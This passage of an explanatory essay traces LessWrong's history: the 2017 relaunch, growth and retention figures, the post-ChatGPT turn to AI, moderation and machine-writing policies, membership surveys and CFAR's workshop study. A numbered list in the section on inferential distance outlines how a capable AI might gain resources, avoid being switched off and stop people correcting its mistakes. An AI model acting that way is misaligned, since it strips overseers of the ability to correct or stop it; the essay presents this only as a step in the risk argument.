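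To attract readers to the new site, the team also asked Yudkowsky to publish *Inadequate Equilibria* there, his book about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than experts and institutions. The first chapter appeared on 28 October 2017. In 2018 the team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a related site where approved researchers discuss alignment. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so researchers could write for both specialists and LessWrong's readers.

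### What recovered

In May 2019, a member of the team published an analysis of logged-in users' activity, which found that the number of people writing posts each month had returned to about 75 percent of historical levels, not counting posts with two upvotes or fewer. The number had started rising in September and October 2017. The beta and Yudkowsky's book came out within six weeks of each other, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed.

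New people were joining too, and more of them were voting and reading each month than at any time in the old site's history. Sixty percent of voters had cast their first vote within the previous two years. The true share of newcomers was probably somewhat lower, because many old members had opened new accounts.

Comments did not recover in the same way. The typical user now visited on two or three days a month, compared with four or five up to 2014. The typical post was about 1,000 words, twice as long as before. The analyst suspected that the sort of conversation people once had on LessWrong had moved to Facebook, and that they were using the new site for something else. If so, rebuilding LessWrong revived its essays more than its discussions.

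A volunteer who helps run GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, had published his own graphs in 2018. One reader noticed a slow decline in comments per post and was surprised that the relaunch had made so little difference. Habryka replied that the median had risen slightly, but agreed that the overall effect was fairly minor. The two analyses are consistent, since the clearest improvement was in the number of people writing posts.

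The recovery soon levelled off because about as many people were leaving as arriving, according to the team's figures. In a quick check that the analyst did not fully trust, about 30 percent of new users returned in their first month, much as before, but only about 5 percent were still returning after three months, compared with about 20 percent on the old site.

One team member suggested that the site would begin to grow exponentially if people stayed even slightly longer. That would be true only if those who stayed also brought in others.

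### The shift toward AI

Few LessWrong users wanted the site to pay more attention to AI. In the 2016 survey, 1,459 people said how much attention a successor to the site should give it. Of these, 454 (31 percent) wanted less than before, 184 (13 percent) wanted more, and the rest wanted about the same. The Alignment Forum then brought in a steady supply of technical posts, but they drew little discussion at first. In 2018, one longtime user found it strange that they got so few comments compared with the old debates on decision theory.

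The balance changed after 2022. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI, which had once seemed a remote subject, was suddenly in the news every day. By the following spring, moderators were dealing with many new users who had come to talk about AI. Readers who want other subjects can reduce or hide AI posts on their front pages.

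Without a yearly count of posts tagged as AI, the size of the shift can only be judged indirectly. Lightcone, as the LessWrong team has called itself since 2021, reports that chatbots now send people to the site for discussions of AI, and that activity was higher on many measures in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, than in 2024. A burst of public interest that brought in people who did not all stay would produce such a peak. News about AI may therefore have contributed as much to the site's larger audience as the rebuilding of 2017 did, and some of these readers may have little interest in the reasoning skills that LessWrong set out to teach.

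## Did the community stay small by choice?

Only a tiny share of the people who come across LessWrong join, and some members have thought this is how it should be. In their view, the community stayed small because it expected newcomers to read a lot, discouraged poor contributions and never tried very hard to recruit. Two of Yudkowsky's essays on how groups decline gave members reasons to be selective, though they differ on whom a forum should keep out.

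### How forums lose their best members

In "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism" (April 2009), Yudkowsky compared a good forum to a garden that attracts people with the quality of its conversation. Then someone arrives who posts foolish comments. If the newcomer is articulate, the regulars feel they have to correct the mistakes, and the corrections take over the discussion. Most regulars stay because they have already invested a lot in the forum, but it now attracts fewer good newcomers. When a second fool arrives, the two start replying to each other, and the members with the highest standards, who usually have somewhere better to go, begin to leave.

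Yudkowsky blamed moderators who wait too long to act. He thought people trained in universities see any removal as censorship, and forget that high fees and fear of the professor already keep troublemakers out of lecture halls. LessWrong had a voting system, so he asked ordinary users to moderate by voting. He told users who were afraid to downvote a weak comment because they might look like censors to trust their judgment, saying that nine times out of ten the comment really was weak. He based this on his experience of earlier forums and gave no supporting figures.

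Yudkowsky's essay is about keeping a forum alive, and he doesn't recommend keeping one small. If he was right, strict moderation could make a community larger. The invented community has 2,000 members, and each year 400 people join and 20 percent of members leave. If stricter rules turn away 100 of the 400 and the exit rate stays the same, the community will shrink to 1,500. But if better conversation reduces the exit rate to 15 percent, the community will stay at 2,000 (300 / 0.15), and any further reduction will make it grow.

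Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, described a different kind of departure. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier a little higher than the atoms' average energy. Occasionally a collision gives one atom enough energy to escape. The escaping atom takes more than the average energy with it, so the average energy of the remaining atoms falls.

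He used this to explain why some cults become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that people who have given away their property can't bear to admit a mistake, so each becomes more certain. Yudkowsky pointed out that a group can become more fervent even if none of its members do, because the doubters leave first. Suppose ten members have levels of certainty from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.5. If the three least certain leave, the average rises to 7, and the member at 4, who used to be near the middle, is now the most sceptical. The remaining members then hear fewer objections, which may make them more certain too.

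One of his examples was the Objectivists, followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. Many left after learning of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, and those who believed in her most stayed. Another example came from the book *When Prophecy Fails*, in which a cult member leaves as soon as a promised flying saucer fails to land. That case may not be sound, since by November 2025 LessWrong users were commenting on a post titled "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'", but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

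Yudkowsky concluded in 2007 that groups should tolerate dissenters well past the point where removing them seems justified, because once the oddest member leaves, someone else becomes the oddest. In a footnote to *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, he suggested keeping a few articulate troublemakers because they make milder disagreement look reasonable. He was less patient with people who didn't know the subject, and thought a technical mailing list must be willing to exclude them, even if they were kind, to get any work done. He added that his theory of moderation might not have worked very well for him in practice.

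The 2007 essay argues for protecting articulate troublemakers, but the 2009 essay treats them as the most damaging kind of fool. A moderator who wanted to follow both would have to tell useful dissenters from persistent fools, and neither essay explains how to do that.

Leaving the decision to voters also has dangers. In a discussion under *Discourse Norms*, one writer objected that the communities they had seen fail were ruined by people who downvoted opinions they disliked, and by moderators who helped their friends. LessWrong had the first problem in the years before 2016, when one user mass-downvoted his opponents from many fake accounts. Yudkowsky had worried that users would be too timid to vote, and had not planned for this kind of abuse.

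### Easy entry in the early years

LessWrong's first formal barrier was low. New users needed 20 points of karma to publish a post but none to comment. Regulars made a heavier, informal demand by telling newcomers to read the Sequences, which meant a week of full-time reading.

Many people ignored that advice without being shut out. In the 2011 and 2012 censuses, more than 40 percent of respondents had not read even half of the Sequences, and those respondents were keener than the average visitor. Some members wanted a higher bar. By April 2012 they were arguing under a post titled "Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough". ("Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, which hid the joke from search engines.)

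The title of the Sequences' official ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, was a later attempt to select readers. In *Announcement*, Bensinger wrote that it was meant to "filter for readers" who were interested in weird intellectual topics or could at least tolerate them. He advised fans who wanted to promote the book to concentrate on people who already liked at least two of science, philosophy and mathematics. He was still looking for readers, though, and aiming at a narrow audience doesn't imply wanting it to stay small. He asked fans to try many ways of promoting the book and report what worked, and he planned a stronger marketing campaign for the shorter printed volumes.

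### The stricter rules of 2023

LessWrong became much harder to enter in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Traffic had doubled in a year, and many of the new users wanted to talk about AI but had little interest in the site's standards of argument. In *LW team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator announced that new users' comments would stay hidden until approved. The moderators now expected participants to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, though they could have learned them elsewhere, for instance by reading the physicist Richard Feynman.

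The same moderator wrote that LessWrong had "always had a goal of being a well-kept garden" and compared it to a university, which welcomes undergraduates who aren't yet doing original research but doesn't admit everyone. A first post was therefore like an admissions essay. It should make its main point in about three sentences, because moderators had little time for each submission. Posts about AI would face a higher standard than others, simply because there were so many of them.

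The team also drafted an explanation for people whose posts it rejected. In it, the team distinguished challenges to the site's basic assumptions, which were welcome, from objections that members had already spent hundreds of hours answering, such as the idea that people could just unplug a dangerous computer. The distinction is reasonable, but a newcomer can't easily tell which kind of objection they have, and the core readings, according to the draft, came to more than half a million words.

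Readers disagreed about how much to expect of newcomers. One wanted them to have read at least 80 percent of the Sequences, and said that not having to keep explaining the basics would make this reader comment more. Yudkowsky had described the same pattern in 2009, with serious members withdrawing from conversations that have become dull. Another reader had picked up the site's habits without much of the reading, and was nervous about pushing the reading too hard. A third warned that even having to deal with a moderator could put good newcomers off.

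Someone else was building a language-model program to test whether people had absorbed the Sequences. Another person replied that it would probably measure "password-guessing" (repeating the expected words) better than understanding. Yudkowsky's essay about the physics students and the metal plate describes this problem.

The moderators relied heavily on rate limits, which cap how often a person can post or comment. One moderator proposed that everyone start with a limit of one comment a day and one post a week, which would be loosened for those whose contributions were upvoted. In *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, a commenter suggested starting people with no limit and restricting them to one message a day only if their first comment was downvoted.

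In *What's with all the bans recently*, a moderator explained that he preferred limits to bans because a person limited to one comment every three days can still complain about the limit and answer questions under their own posts. He also said that almost all the restricted users were trying to apply what they had read, but the team restricted them anyway because it judged their comments by quality, not effort.

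Better teaching might have helped some of these people stay, but the team had little time for it. A moderator wrote in *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong* that the work already took a couple of person-hours a day and was increasing. Even working on it full-time, the whole team could not keep giving everyone careful feedback. Some newcomers therefore left without learning what they had done wrong.

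### Submissions written by machines

By 2025, moderators also had to decide whether a person had written a post. In March they published the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which barred first-time writers from using any text produced by a language model. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added a good deal of their own and vouched for everything they posted. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

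Much of that year's surge in new content broke this policy. Lightcone charted rejected posts by month but gave no totals in the text, so the increase is clearer than its size. The new moderation tools only partly offset the extra work. If they saved 40 percent of the time on each item, three times as many items would still take 1.8 times as long to process as before (3 × 0.6).

The number of rejected posts is a poor measure of how many people LessWrong turned away, because one person with a chatbot can submit ten essays in an afternoon without wanting to join the community. But the volume of these submissions made things harder for sincere newcomers, whose posts waited in the same queue and whose readers had become more suspicious. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member described taking a break from the recommended reading to look through the rejected posts and learn what was unacceptable.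 The member was surprised by how many the moderators had rejected because they knew or suspected that a language model had written them.

LessWrong changed its rules again in 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Writers must now put text from a language model in a marked block, although they may still accept a model's light corrections to their own sentences. Software rejects posts that seem to contain unmarked machine text, including those by established users, who previously faced a looser check. The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as its author's own testimony.

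One user called the new policy a ban and predicted that honest people would obey it while others got away with breaking it. A moderator replied that the new policy was more permissive than the old one in almost every respect, since anyone could now publish machine-written text if they labelled it. The change makes little difference to newcomers, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of labelled machine-written text.

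### Quality or growth

The fullest argument over whether the community should try to grow took place on the EA Forum in 2018, a year after LessWrong's relaunch. In *Rationality as an EA Cause Area*, a user called casebash wrote that effective altruism had groups at most major universities, a multi-billion-dollar foundation behind it and more organisations than people could keep track of. The rationality community, by comparison, had struggled just to revive its website, and had no conference and no organisation whose job was to help it grow.

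Casebash thought the main reason was that the people most able to run such projects had gone to work on effective altruism or AI risk. Both fields had gained from this, but by drawing these people away they might be undermining LessWrong, which had supplied many of their recruits. Casebash proposed a small organisation to promote rationality, as an experiment that would probably achieve little but might achieve a great deal.

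A member of the team that had built the new LessWrong disagreed. He said that academic physics, successful startups and the rationality community were not movements. All three need to grow to some extent, he argued, but each has its own purpose, whereas most movements want something like political power. He cited the startup investor Paul Graham's advice to hire as few people as possible, and guessed that the fields with the worst replication problems had all grown fast at some point. He thought the important question was whether a community could maintain its quality at its current size.

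Someone replied that the community was small more because nobody had put much work into growing it than because of worries about quality. The team member did not deny this, but said that it is easy to grow too early, that most of the obvious ways to grow would do harm, and that improving tools for existing members was a better use of resources.

One side was explaining why the community was small, while the other was arguing that it should not rush to grow. The two claims are compatible, but the reply about lack of effort fits the history better as an explanation. From 2012 to 2017, LessWrong had no full-time staff to improve the site, let alone recruit for it.

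Effective altruism, which put more effort into recruiting, is nearly four times as large as LessWrong, whether measured by survey respondents or Reddit subscribers. The two movements differ in many other ways, so recruitment can't explain the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that an organised campaign might have made the rationality community several times larger, though still small.

At least one organisation tried to reach the general public. Commenters recalled that Intentional Insights, a nonprofit run by Gleb Tsipursky, had placed many articles in news outlets. Some members thought the articles were poor and feared they would give rationality a bad name and attract the wrong people. So concern about quality sometimes made members reluctant to support people who tried to grow the community.

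Another newcomer in the same discussion wanted a step-by-step guide for beginners that was easier to get into than LessWrong. He said he had posted the idea on LessWrong and been ignored or dismissed. He first got encouragement on the EA Forum, where someone told him about Clearer Thinking, a site of free tools for better reasoning. He had already come from that site, whose founder, Spencer Greenberg, had sent him to LessWrong when he asked about a community.

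Habryka, who led the LessWrong team, thought casebash underestimated how far the community's ideas had spread. He guessed that ten times as many people had read the Sequences as had read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and that a hundred times as many had read HPMOR. If he was even roughly right, the rationality community had more readers than effective altruism despite being smaller, but lacked a way to turn them into members.

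### Which came first, the limits or the decline?

The dates do not fit well with the idea that selection kept LessWrong small. If it had, the limits should have come before the site stopped growing in early 2012, or at least have tightened as the site shrank.

| Limit or argument | Date | What was happening to LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 karma needed to post | March 2009 | New and growing |
| Yudkowsky's call to downvote more freely | April 2009 | New and growing |
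| Ebook title meant to filter readers | March 2015 | Losing writers and traffic |
| Case for quality over growth | 2018 | Recovering after the relaunch |
| Approval of newcomers' comments | Spring 2023 | Traffic had doubled in a year |
| No AI text in first posts | March 2025 | Heading for its busiest year |

The two earliest limits were in place throughout LessWrong's best years of growth, so they can't have been much of an obstacle by themselves. During the decline, the site had too little moderation, if anything. It adopted the strict rules because it was busier than ever. They may have turned away some of the people who discovered LessWrong after ChatGPT, but few newcomers stayed even before the rules changed. In 2019, four years earlier, only about 5 percent of new users were still returning after three months.

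The people who argued in 2018 for staying small had not chosen the community's size, because it had stopped growing six years earlier. They may still have been right that the size suited them. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2009 to raise the general standard of thinking, which a few thousand people could hardly do. But they were enough to supply AI safety with researchers, and many of the most capable members went on to work in that field.

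Members have also worked hard to reach the public. In 2025 Lightcone designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, written by the AI Futures Project with help from Scott Alexander. Lightcone counted more than nine million views of the site that year, about two fifths as many as all of LessWrong received. Lightcone also helped MIRI launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a New York Times bestseller.

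People who wanted to stay unnoticed would not have done any of this. But neither project asks its audience to join anything. A reader can finish the scenario or the book, accept its argument about AI, and never learn that the Sequences exist. Lightcone judges LessWrong in much the same way. It told donors that the site's record traffic in 2025 would matter only if it reached people with influence over the future and improved their decisions.

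## Did the writing and its subject appeal only to a narrow group?

If members did not keep the community small on purpose, perhaps few outsiders wanted to join it. People who think so have blamed the style of the essays, the strangeness of the argument about AI, the sort of people who gathered around it, and a shortage of other people who might be interested. Better writing could fix the style, but publicity would attract few new members if everyone likely to join had already heard of LessWrong.

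### A taste for the Sequences

In a LessWrong exchange, one reader wondered whether the community's outlook was rare because most people cannot enjoy reality without gods or horoscopes. Another person suggested a more ordinary reason, that many people immediately dislike the Sequences because they are idiosyncratic and half autobiographical, with few citations and often grandiose language.

A defender of the Sequences asked what their "few citations" were being compared with, since the average website has hardly any. The reply was that the Sequences don't claim to be average, which seems fair. Yudkowsky asked readers to change how they think about science, morality and their own minds, and he mixed published psychology with his own ideas. Without references, a newcomer can't easily tell them apart.

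Another reader thought the citations mattered little. This reader believed the essays suited people whose background and outlook resembled Yudkowsky's, or his younger self's, though Yudkowsky probably hadn't intended this. The reader thought they appealed to anyone who had once wanted to be Kimball Kinnison, the hero of E. E. Smith's "Lensman" space adventures, and that HPMOR was aimed at only a slightly wider audience.

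The private vocabulary is another obstacle. When the 2023 census asked which lesson people used most, the top two answers, with 14 mentions each, were "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" and "I notice I am confused". A stranger could guess roughly what the second one means. Other answers included the Litany of Tarski (a reminder to want to believe whatever is true), Murphyjitsu (imagining that a plan has failed, then fixing the likeliest cause) and More Dakka (doing much more of something that already works). Members can use these names instead of explaining the ideas again, but a newcomer may have to read a whole essay to learn what one means.

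The same style also attracted the community's keenest readers. One described reading the Sequences in 2012 as revelatory. Another had felt weird for decades for caring about things that nobody nearby seemed to care about, then found a blog by a man on the other side of the planet who cared about them too. The grand tone may have been part of the attraction for such readers because it made their private preoccupations seem important.

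Even committed readers were unsure about recommending LessWrong. In the 2023 census, 84 percent of those who answered thought the site had been good for the world. But their average likelihood of recommending it to a friend or colleague was 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 48 percent chose 6 or lower. Common complaints included arrogant people, intimidating posts and the lack of a good entry point. This hesitation may be one reason friends brought in so few new members.

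Two comparisons suggest that presentation matters. Many of the same lessons appear in HPMOR, the largest source of census respondents, and Scott Alexander's essays on similar ideas have a much larger audience than LessWrong. But Alexander also wrote about medicine and politics, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to style. Most of his readers, and most of HPMOR's, did not become active on LessWrong. An easier style seems to bring in many more readers, but not nearly as many members.

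### The distance from everyday beliefs to AI risk

In "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" (October 2007), Yudkowsky gave his own explanation for why intelligent people failed to follow his arguments. An inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before a conclusion makes sense.

He argued that people evolved in small bands whose members knew much the same things. Someone who had found a new water hole had to say where it was, but did not have to explain what water was for. People therefore expect others to understand them after a single step of explanation. When a claim needs many steps and the speaker skips them, listeners see no support for it and conclude that the speaker is foolish, while the speaker, who finds the claim obvious, concludes that the listeners are foolish.

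Yudkowsky's example was a biologist who tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation of the evidence. This works because physicists have learned from the history of their subject why simple explanations deserve trust. To someone without that training, the same argument can sound like a matter of taste. Yudkowsky recommended starting with what the audience already accepts and supplying every step after that.

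The argument about AI needs a lot of steps. Suppose a listener believes only that people build useful machines and that machines sometimes go wrong. To become worried about AI risk, they would have to accept something like this:

1. Brains produce intelligence by physical means, so a machine could be intelligent too.
2. Human intelligence is not the upper limit.
3. A machine can be very intelligent without caring about people.
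4. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it gains resources and nobody switches it off.
5. Nobody knows how to reliably give a machine the goals people intend.
6. A machine much more capable than people could stop them from correcting a mistake.
7. All this could happen soon enough to be worth working on now.

If 90 percent of listeners accept each step, about 48 percent will accept all seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If 70 percent accept each step, about 8 percent will accept all seven. The real losses are probably smaller, because people who accept the early steps are more likely to accept the later ones. Still, an argument can lose most of its audience even if most people accept each step.

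Members can also use the idea of inferential distance to dismiss every critic as someone who has not read far enough. But Robin Hanson had followed the whole argument and still rejected Yudkowsky's view that one system would quickly get far ahead of the rest. In the 2009 census, 29 of the 114 people with an opinion on the singularity sided with Hanson. They were regular readers who had seen the case for both positions.

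Members did not have to accept every unusual idea, either. Cryonics had many defenders on LessWrong, but in 2023 only 24 survey respondents, fewer than 5 percent, had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. The median respondent gave a person frozen today a 10 percent chance of revival.

Events since 2022 provide a rough test. ChatGPT made it much easier to believe that machines could do some of what minds do, and the last of the seven steps no longer sounds like science fiction. If the length of the argument had been the main barrier, the community should have grown a great deal. Instead, many of the newcomers cared only about AI, and far more people read *AI 2027* without joining anything. People needed less argument to become worried about AI, and they no longer came to that worry through the community.

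Existing members are also divided over AI. In the 2023 census, respondents rated whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavy in alignment content, on a scale where 10 meant yes. About 74 percent chose 6 or higher. But AI content was a common answer both when respondents described the best things about the site and when they described the worst.

### Who joined

In 2023, almost half of census respondents lived in the United States, and three quarters were cisgender men. The middle half of respondents by age were 24 to 36 years old. About 57 percent worked or studied in computing, and 71 percent in computing, engineering, mathematics or physics.

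Respondents to the first census, in 2009, were an even narrower group. The percentages below are of people who answered each question, and the 2023 figures for men and women include transgender respondents.

| | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 558 |
| Men | 96% | 76% |
| Women | 3% | 15% |
| Median age | 25 | 29 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 94% | 79% |
| Atheist | 85% | 78% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 25% |

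The later census listed more political labels, which may explain some of the drop in libertarians. Even so, the respondents had become more varied in most ways, although their work had become less so. According to *2012 Survey Results*, about 38 percent of that year's respondents were in computing, including 3.3 percent in AI. By 2023 the share in AI had risen to 15.6 percent.

The community was narrow partly because its first members came from one blog and one mailing list and told people like themselves about it. The share of women was slightly higher among those who came through HPMOR, which suggests that a different starting point would have produced a different membership.

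The narrow membership could also be a cause. A woman who goes to a meetup and finds nine men there may not return, and someone with no interest in software may find little to talk about. The censuses can't measure this, because people who leave for such reasons don't take them.

But the imbalance between men and women can explain only part of why the community stayed small. If the 2023 census had included as many women as men, it would have had about 60 percent more respondents, but the community would still have been small.

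Differences between countries are larger. In 2012, Finland had one respondent for every 367,000 people, Germany one for every 1.5 million and Russia one for every 11.5 million. Language probably explains some of this, although most Finns do not speak English at home either. Finland's rate is based on only about fifteen people, so it may be partly due to chance. At Finland's rate, the United States would have had about a third more respondents.

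Membership is rare even among people who work in computing, the group LessWrong attracts most. If the higher estimate of 3,000 firm members is right, half of them are American, and 57 percent of those Americans work in computing, then about 850 American computing workers are members. The United States has roughly five million people in computing and mathematical jobs, so at most about one in 6,000 of them belongs.

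Other groups with a similar membership have grown larger. Effective altruism's 2024 survey also found a mostly white and male community, but it had several times as many respondents as LessWrong's census. In *the general social survey and the acx survey*, the organizer of the recent LessWrong censuses treats Alexander's readers as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. The organizer assumes this for convenience, but if it is right, demographics cannot explain why Alexander's survey draws over ten times as many people as the LessWrong census.

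### Had everyone suitable already heard?

One member used to think that recruitment was the best way forward. The Sequences had impressed them, so they reasoned that the text must be able to impress others, and they considered giving away a few copies of HPMOR at a local mathematics college. They later gave up on the idea. They argued that most nerds had already heard of the rationalists through the internet, and that those who had not joined were probably not interested. They thought there might be an exception or two, but not enough to start a local meetup.

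The argument that the writing and its subject appealed only to a narrow group assumes that one encounter is enough to show whether someone is interested. One effective altruist described three early encounters that didn't get them involved: an interview with Toby Ord, some of the Sequences, which they read because of their first job, and HPMOR, which a friend recommended. They became involved only after another friend took an internship at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity. Anyone who had checked after the first three encounters would have concluded that this person wasn't interested.

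More possible members also enter their late teens and twenties every year, so even a community that had already reached everyone suitable would keep gaining members as its size leveled off. This is roughly what seems to have happened at LessWrong.

But the argument is right only if suitable people are extremely rare. If half of the 200 to 400 newcomers needed each year are American, then only 100 to 200 of the roughly four million Americans who turn 18 each year would be suitable, or one in 20,000 to 40,000. It seems more likely that many others could become interested but never encounter the ideas in a form, or through a person, that suits them.

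The average age in the census rose only four years in eight, from 28 in 2016 to 32 in 2024, so younger people were still arriving, though apparently too slowly to keep the average steady as they had before 2014. Some of the increase may only reflect who took the later censuses. In 2024, 42 of the 260 people who said how they had found LessWrong had been in the community for a year or less.

A more limited version of the argument is easier to believe. The organizer of the 2023 census thought that Harry Potter fan fiction had probably already reached most of the people it could. But HPMOR had reached people that an economist's blog could not, so he suggested that a rock musical about Bayes' theorem or a popular video game that trained good thinking might reach others. Other rationalist fiction had brought in only about 1 percent of respondents, so writing more of it was not enough.

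### The same question about effective altruism

The fullest debate about saturation concerned effective altruism. In early 2021, a blogger asked why the movement had not grown since 2015, even though its funders were paying for growth. Google searches for its name had peaked in 2017, then fallen back to about their 2015 level. Donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell had risen sharply until 2015, then appeared to level off.

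Among other explanations, the blogger considered whether the movement's moral demands and its fondness for numbers had alienated people. But both had been there from the start, when the movement grew quickly. The style of the Sequences also didn't prevent LessWrong from growing until 2012. Early growth doesn't rule out these explanations, though, because a barrier that never changes can still hold down the number of newcomers each year, so that a young community grows for a while and then levels off.

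LessWrong's decline might also have cut off a source of recruits, if its readers moved to Alexander's blog. But searches for his blog had been flat since 2015 too. Funding may have stalled, or it may have kept effective altruism from shrinking. The search figures might also be misleading, since people who already belong to a movement have little reason to search for its name.

The blogger leaned toward the idea that an interest in effective altruism is close to innate, though not necessarily present from birth. On this view, the movement grew quickly while people with that interest were discovering it, and stopped growing once most of them had found it. The blogger had persuaded friends of every point in the argument without getting any of them to join. If that experience is common, inferential distance is only part of the problem, because people can accept every point and still not want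 to join.

A LessWrong reader agreed, and guessed that a test given to 13-year-olds could predict fairly reliably who would like the site twenty years later. The reader admitted to generalizing from one example. The 2009 census had already found that people who had been around longer were more likely to believe in cryonics and in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both of which Yudkowsky had argued for. He may have persuaded them, or the people he failed to persuade may have left.

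Peter Hurford, who studied the movement's growth, doubted both the facts and the explanation. Surveys showed that more than 95 percent of American university students had never heard of effective altruism, so the movement still had many people to reach. He also said that almost nobody except 80,000 Hours had put serious effort into growth since 2015. By one commenter's reading of GiveWell's chart, donations excluding those from the largest funder had risen from $43.4 million in 2015 to $83.3 million in 2019.

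Others said slower growth had been partly deliberate. Two popular books and much press coverage in 2015 had brought in many people, and leaders then concentrated on helping them find useful work. Alexander added that a very rich donor's arrival had made ordinary members' donations seem less important, while good jobs in the movement had become harder to get. On this account, the movement had less work for the many people willing to help.

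Personal accounts differed on how narrow the appeal was. One organizer's local group talked to more than 800 people over the years with only marginal results, including at least one person's pledge of a tenth of their income. At Brown University, more than 100 students went through a reading programme in two years. An organizer there said that few people in such programmes agreed with everything at the start, that more arrived caring about a single cause, and that some were put off at first but later changed their minds. One Christian resisted friends' arguments for a long time, until a post by another Christian made giving to the poor seem like part of their faith.

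In a follow-up, the blogger conceded that effective altruism was stagnating in some ways but not others, and that this was largely planned. The debate showed that how many people seem receptive depends on who explains the ideas and what they ask people to do next. It did not settle whether some people are naturally receptive.

### More visitors in 2025

LessWrong's record traffic in 2025 shows that the site had not run out of people to reach, even if only half of the reported increase was real. But the member who gave up on recruitment thought that everyone likely to join had already heard of the site. The traffic does not necessarily refute that, because a visitor who follows a chatbot's link to one essay about AI may not be likely to join.

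The new visitors are evidence against saturation only if they include more people who come back, open accounts and are still taking part a year later. Lightcone's traffic totals don't separate such people from other visitors, and the last census with published results was too early to include the new visitors.

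## Did members gain too little, or cooperate too badly, for the movement to spread?

A visitor who likes an essay still needs a reason to come back. Yudkowsky offered one when he called the pursuit of one's goals "winning", which implied that people who practiced rationality would get more of what they wanted. If that happened often enough, their friends would notice and ask how they did it. But friends have brought in few new members, and people on LessWrong have argued since its first weeks about whether practicing rationality brings noticeable benefits.

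### The argument about winning

In April 2009, five weeks after LessWrong opened to general posting, Scott Alexander published *Extreme Rationality*. He was annoyed by Yudkowsky's view that people who teach rationality should also be successful at something else. Alexander used "extreme rationality" to mean the techniques people learn from LessWrong and similar study, on top of the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He thought that good sense was enormously useful. The extra training had made his own thinking clearer, but he doubted that it did much for anyone's money, status, popularity or scientific work.

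Alexander had little evidence, but the other side had little as well. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had asked readers to list what rationality had done for them. Only a handful answered, and most of the benefits they listed weren't very practical. Anna Salamon, who gave one of the few impressive lists, was surprised, because coincidence and the placebo effect alone should have produced more. Alexander also considered the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had taught an earlier system for clear thinking called general semantics. They did not include an unusual number of geniuses. The only one he knew of who had made a fortune from Korzybski's ideas was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and Hubbard had thrown out most of the content.

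Alexander suggested several reasons why better reasoning might not bring success. People often know what they should do and don't do it, which LessWrong users call akrasia. He compared willpower to the ingredient that runs out first in a chemical reaction, after which adding more of the others makes no difference. Most people also reason well enough about their own business, even if they reason badly about politics. And many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning. Studying calculus doesn't make someone better at pool, for example, although calculus describes how the balls move.

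Height, charm and luck also affect success, so Alexander guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields such as finance. A correlation of 0.1 is very hard to notice in daily life. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone with more of this training than 84 percent of people would on average be more successful than only 54 percent of them. Even if the training caused all of that difference, a colleague would have no reason to ask how the person had succeeded.

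He proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a while and note how often the special techniques might have changed the result. He tried this for a few days and found almost no such cases. He also wrote the post after concluding that he should be studying instead.

One of the first replies listed mistakes that better training should prevent, such as spending years qualifying for a career without looking up what it pays, or driving too close to the car in front to save half a second. Another reader answered that the list itself would help more than the training, because reading everything on LessWrong and Overcoming Bias would take at least 256 times as long as reading the comment.

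A third reader questioned whether successful people are the right ones to look at. In a world where the only way to get rich is to buy lottery tickets that lose money on average, all the rich people made a bad bet, and people who never buy tickets do better on average. Someone else thought rationality was mainly a way to avoid disasters, such as joining a cult. If so, its benefits would be hard to advertise, because nobody can see the disasters that didn't happen.

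The argument has come back every few years, in posts such as "No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?" (November 2018) and "Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?" (December 2019). In a discussion from the 2020s, a member who had expected more from the community concluded that others had probably been disappointed in the same way before. The member predicted that someone else would ask the same question in a few years, and expected to find the answer unsurprising by then. If each new group of readers arrives with high hopes and later lowers them, some will leave at that point.

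Another member replied that self-improvement requires two attitudes that people find hard to combine. The member compared it to building an aircraft, which requires accepting that gravity is real and still wanting to fly. The member thought most people either give up or wish gravity away, and that people who try to improve their lives make the same two mistakes.

A longtime member, writing after the release of ChatGPT, blamed the science behind the training for how little members gained. The Sequences date from a time when psychologists were reporting that tiny cues, such as reading words associated with old age, could change how people behave. Many of those findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, so there was less for a trained person to correct. The member still thought that some plainer habits worked, such as writing down a worry and listing the evidence for and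 against it, but people can learn that from a therapist instead of from LessWrong.

### What happened to people who took the workshops

CFAR, the Berkeley centre that runs the rationality workshops, tried to measure their benefits. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys compared people's survey answers from about a week before a four-day workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey for workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 also took the second. Their average age was about 27.

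The table gives some of the results. The effect size, d, is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
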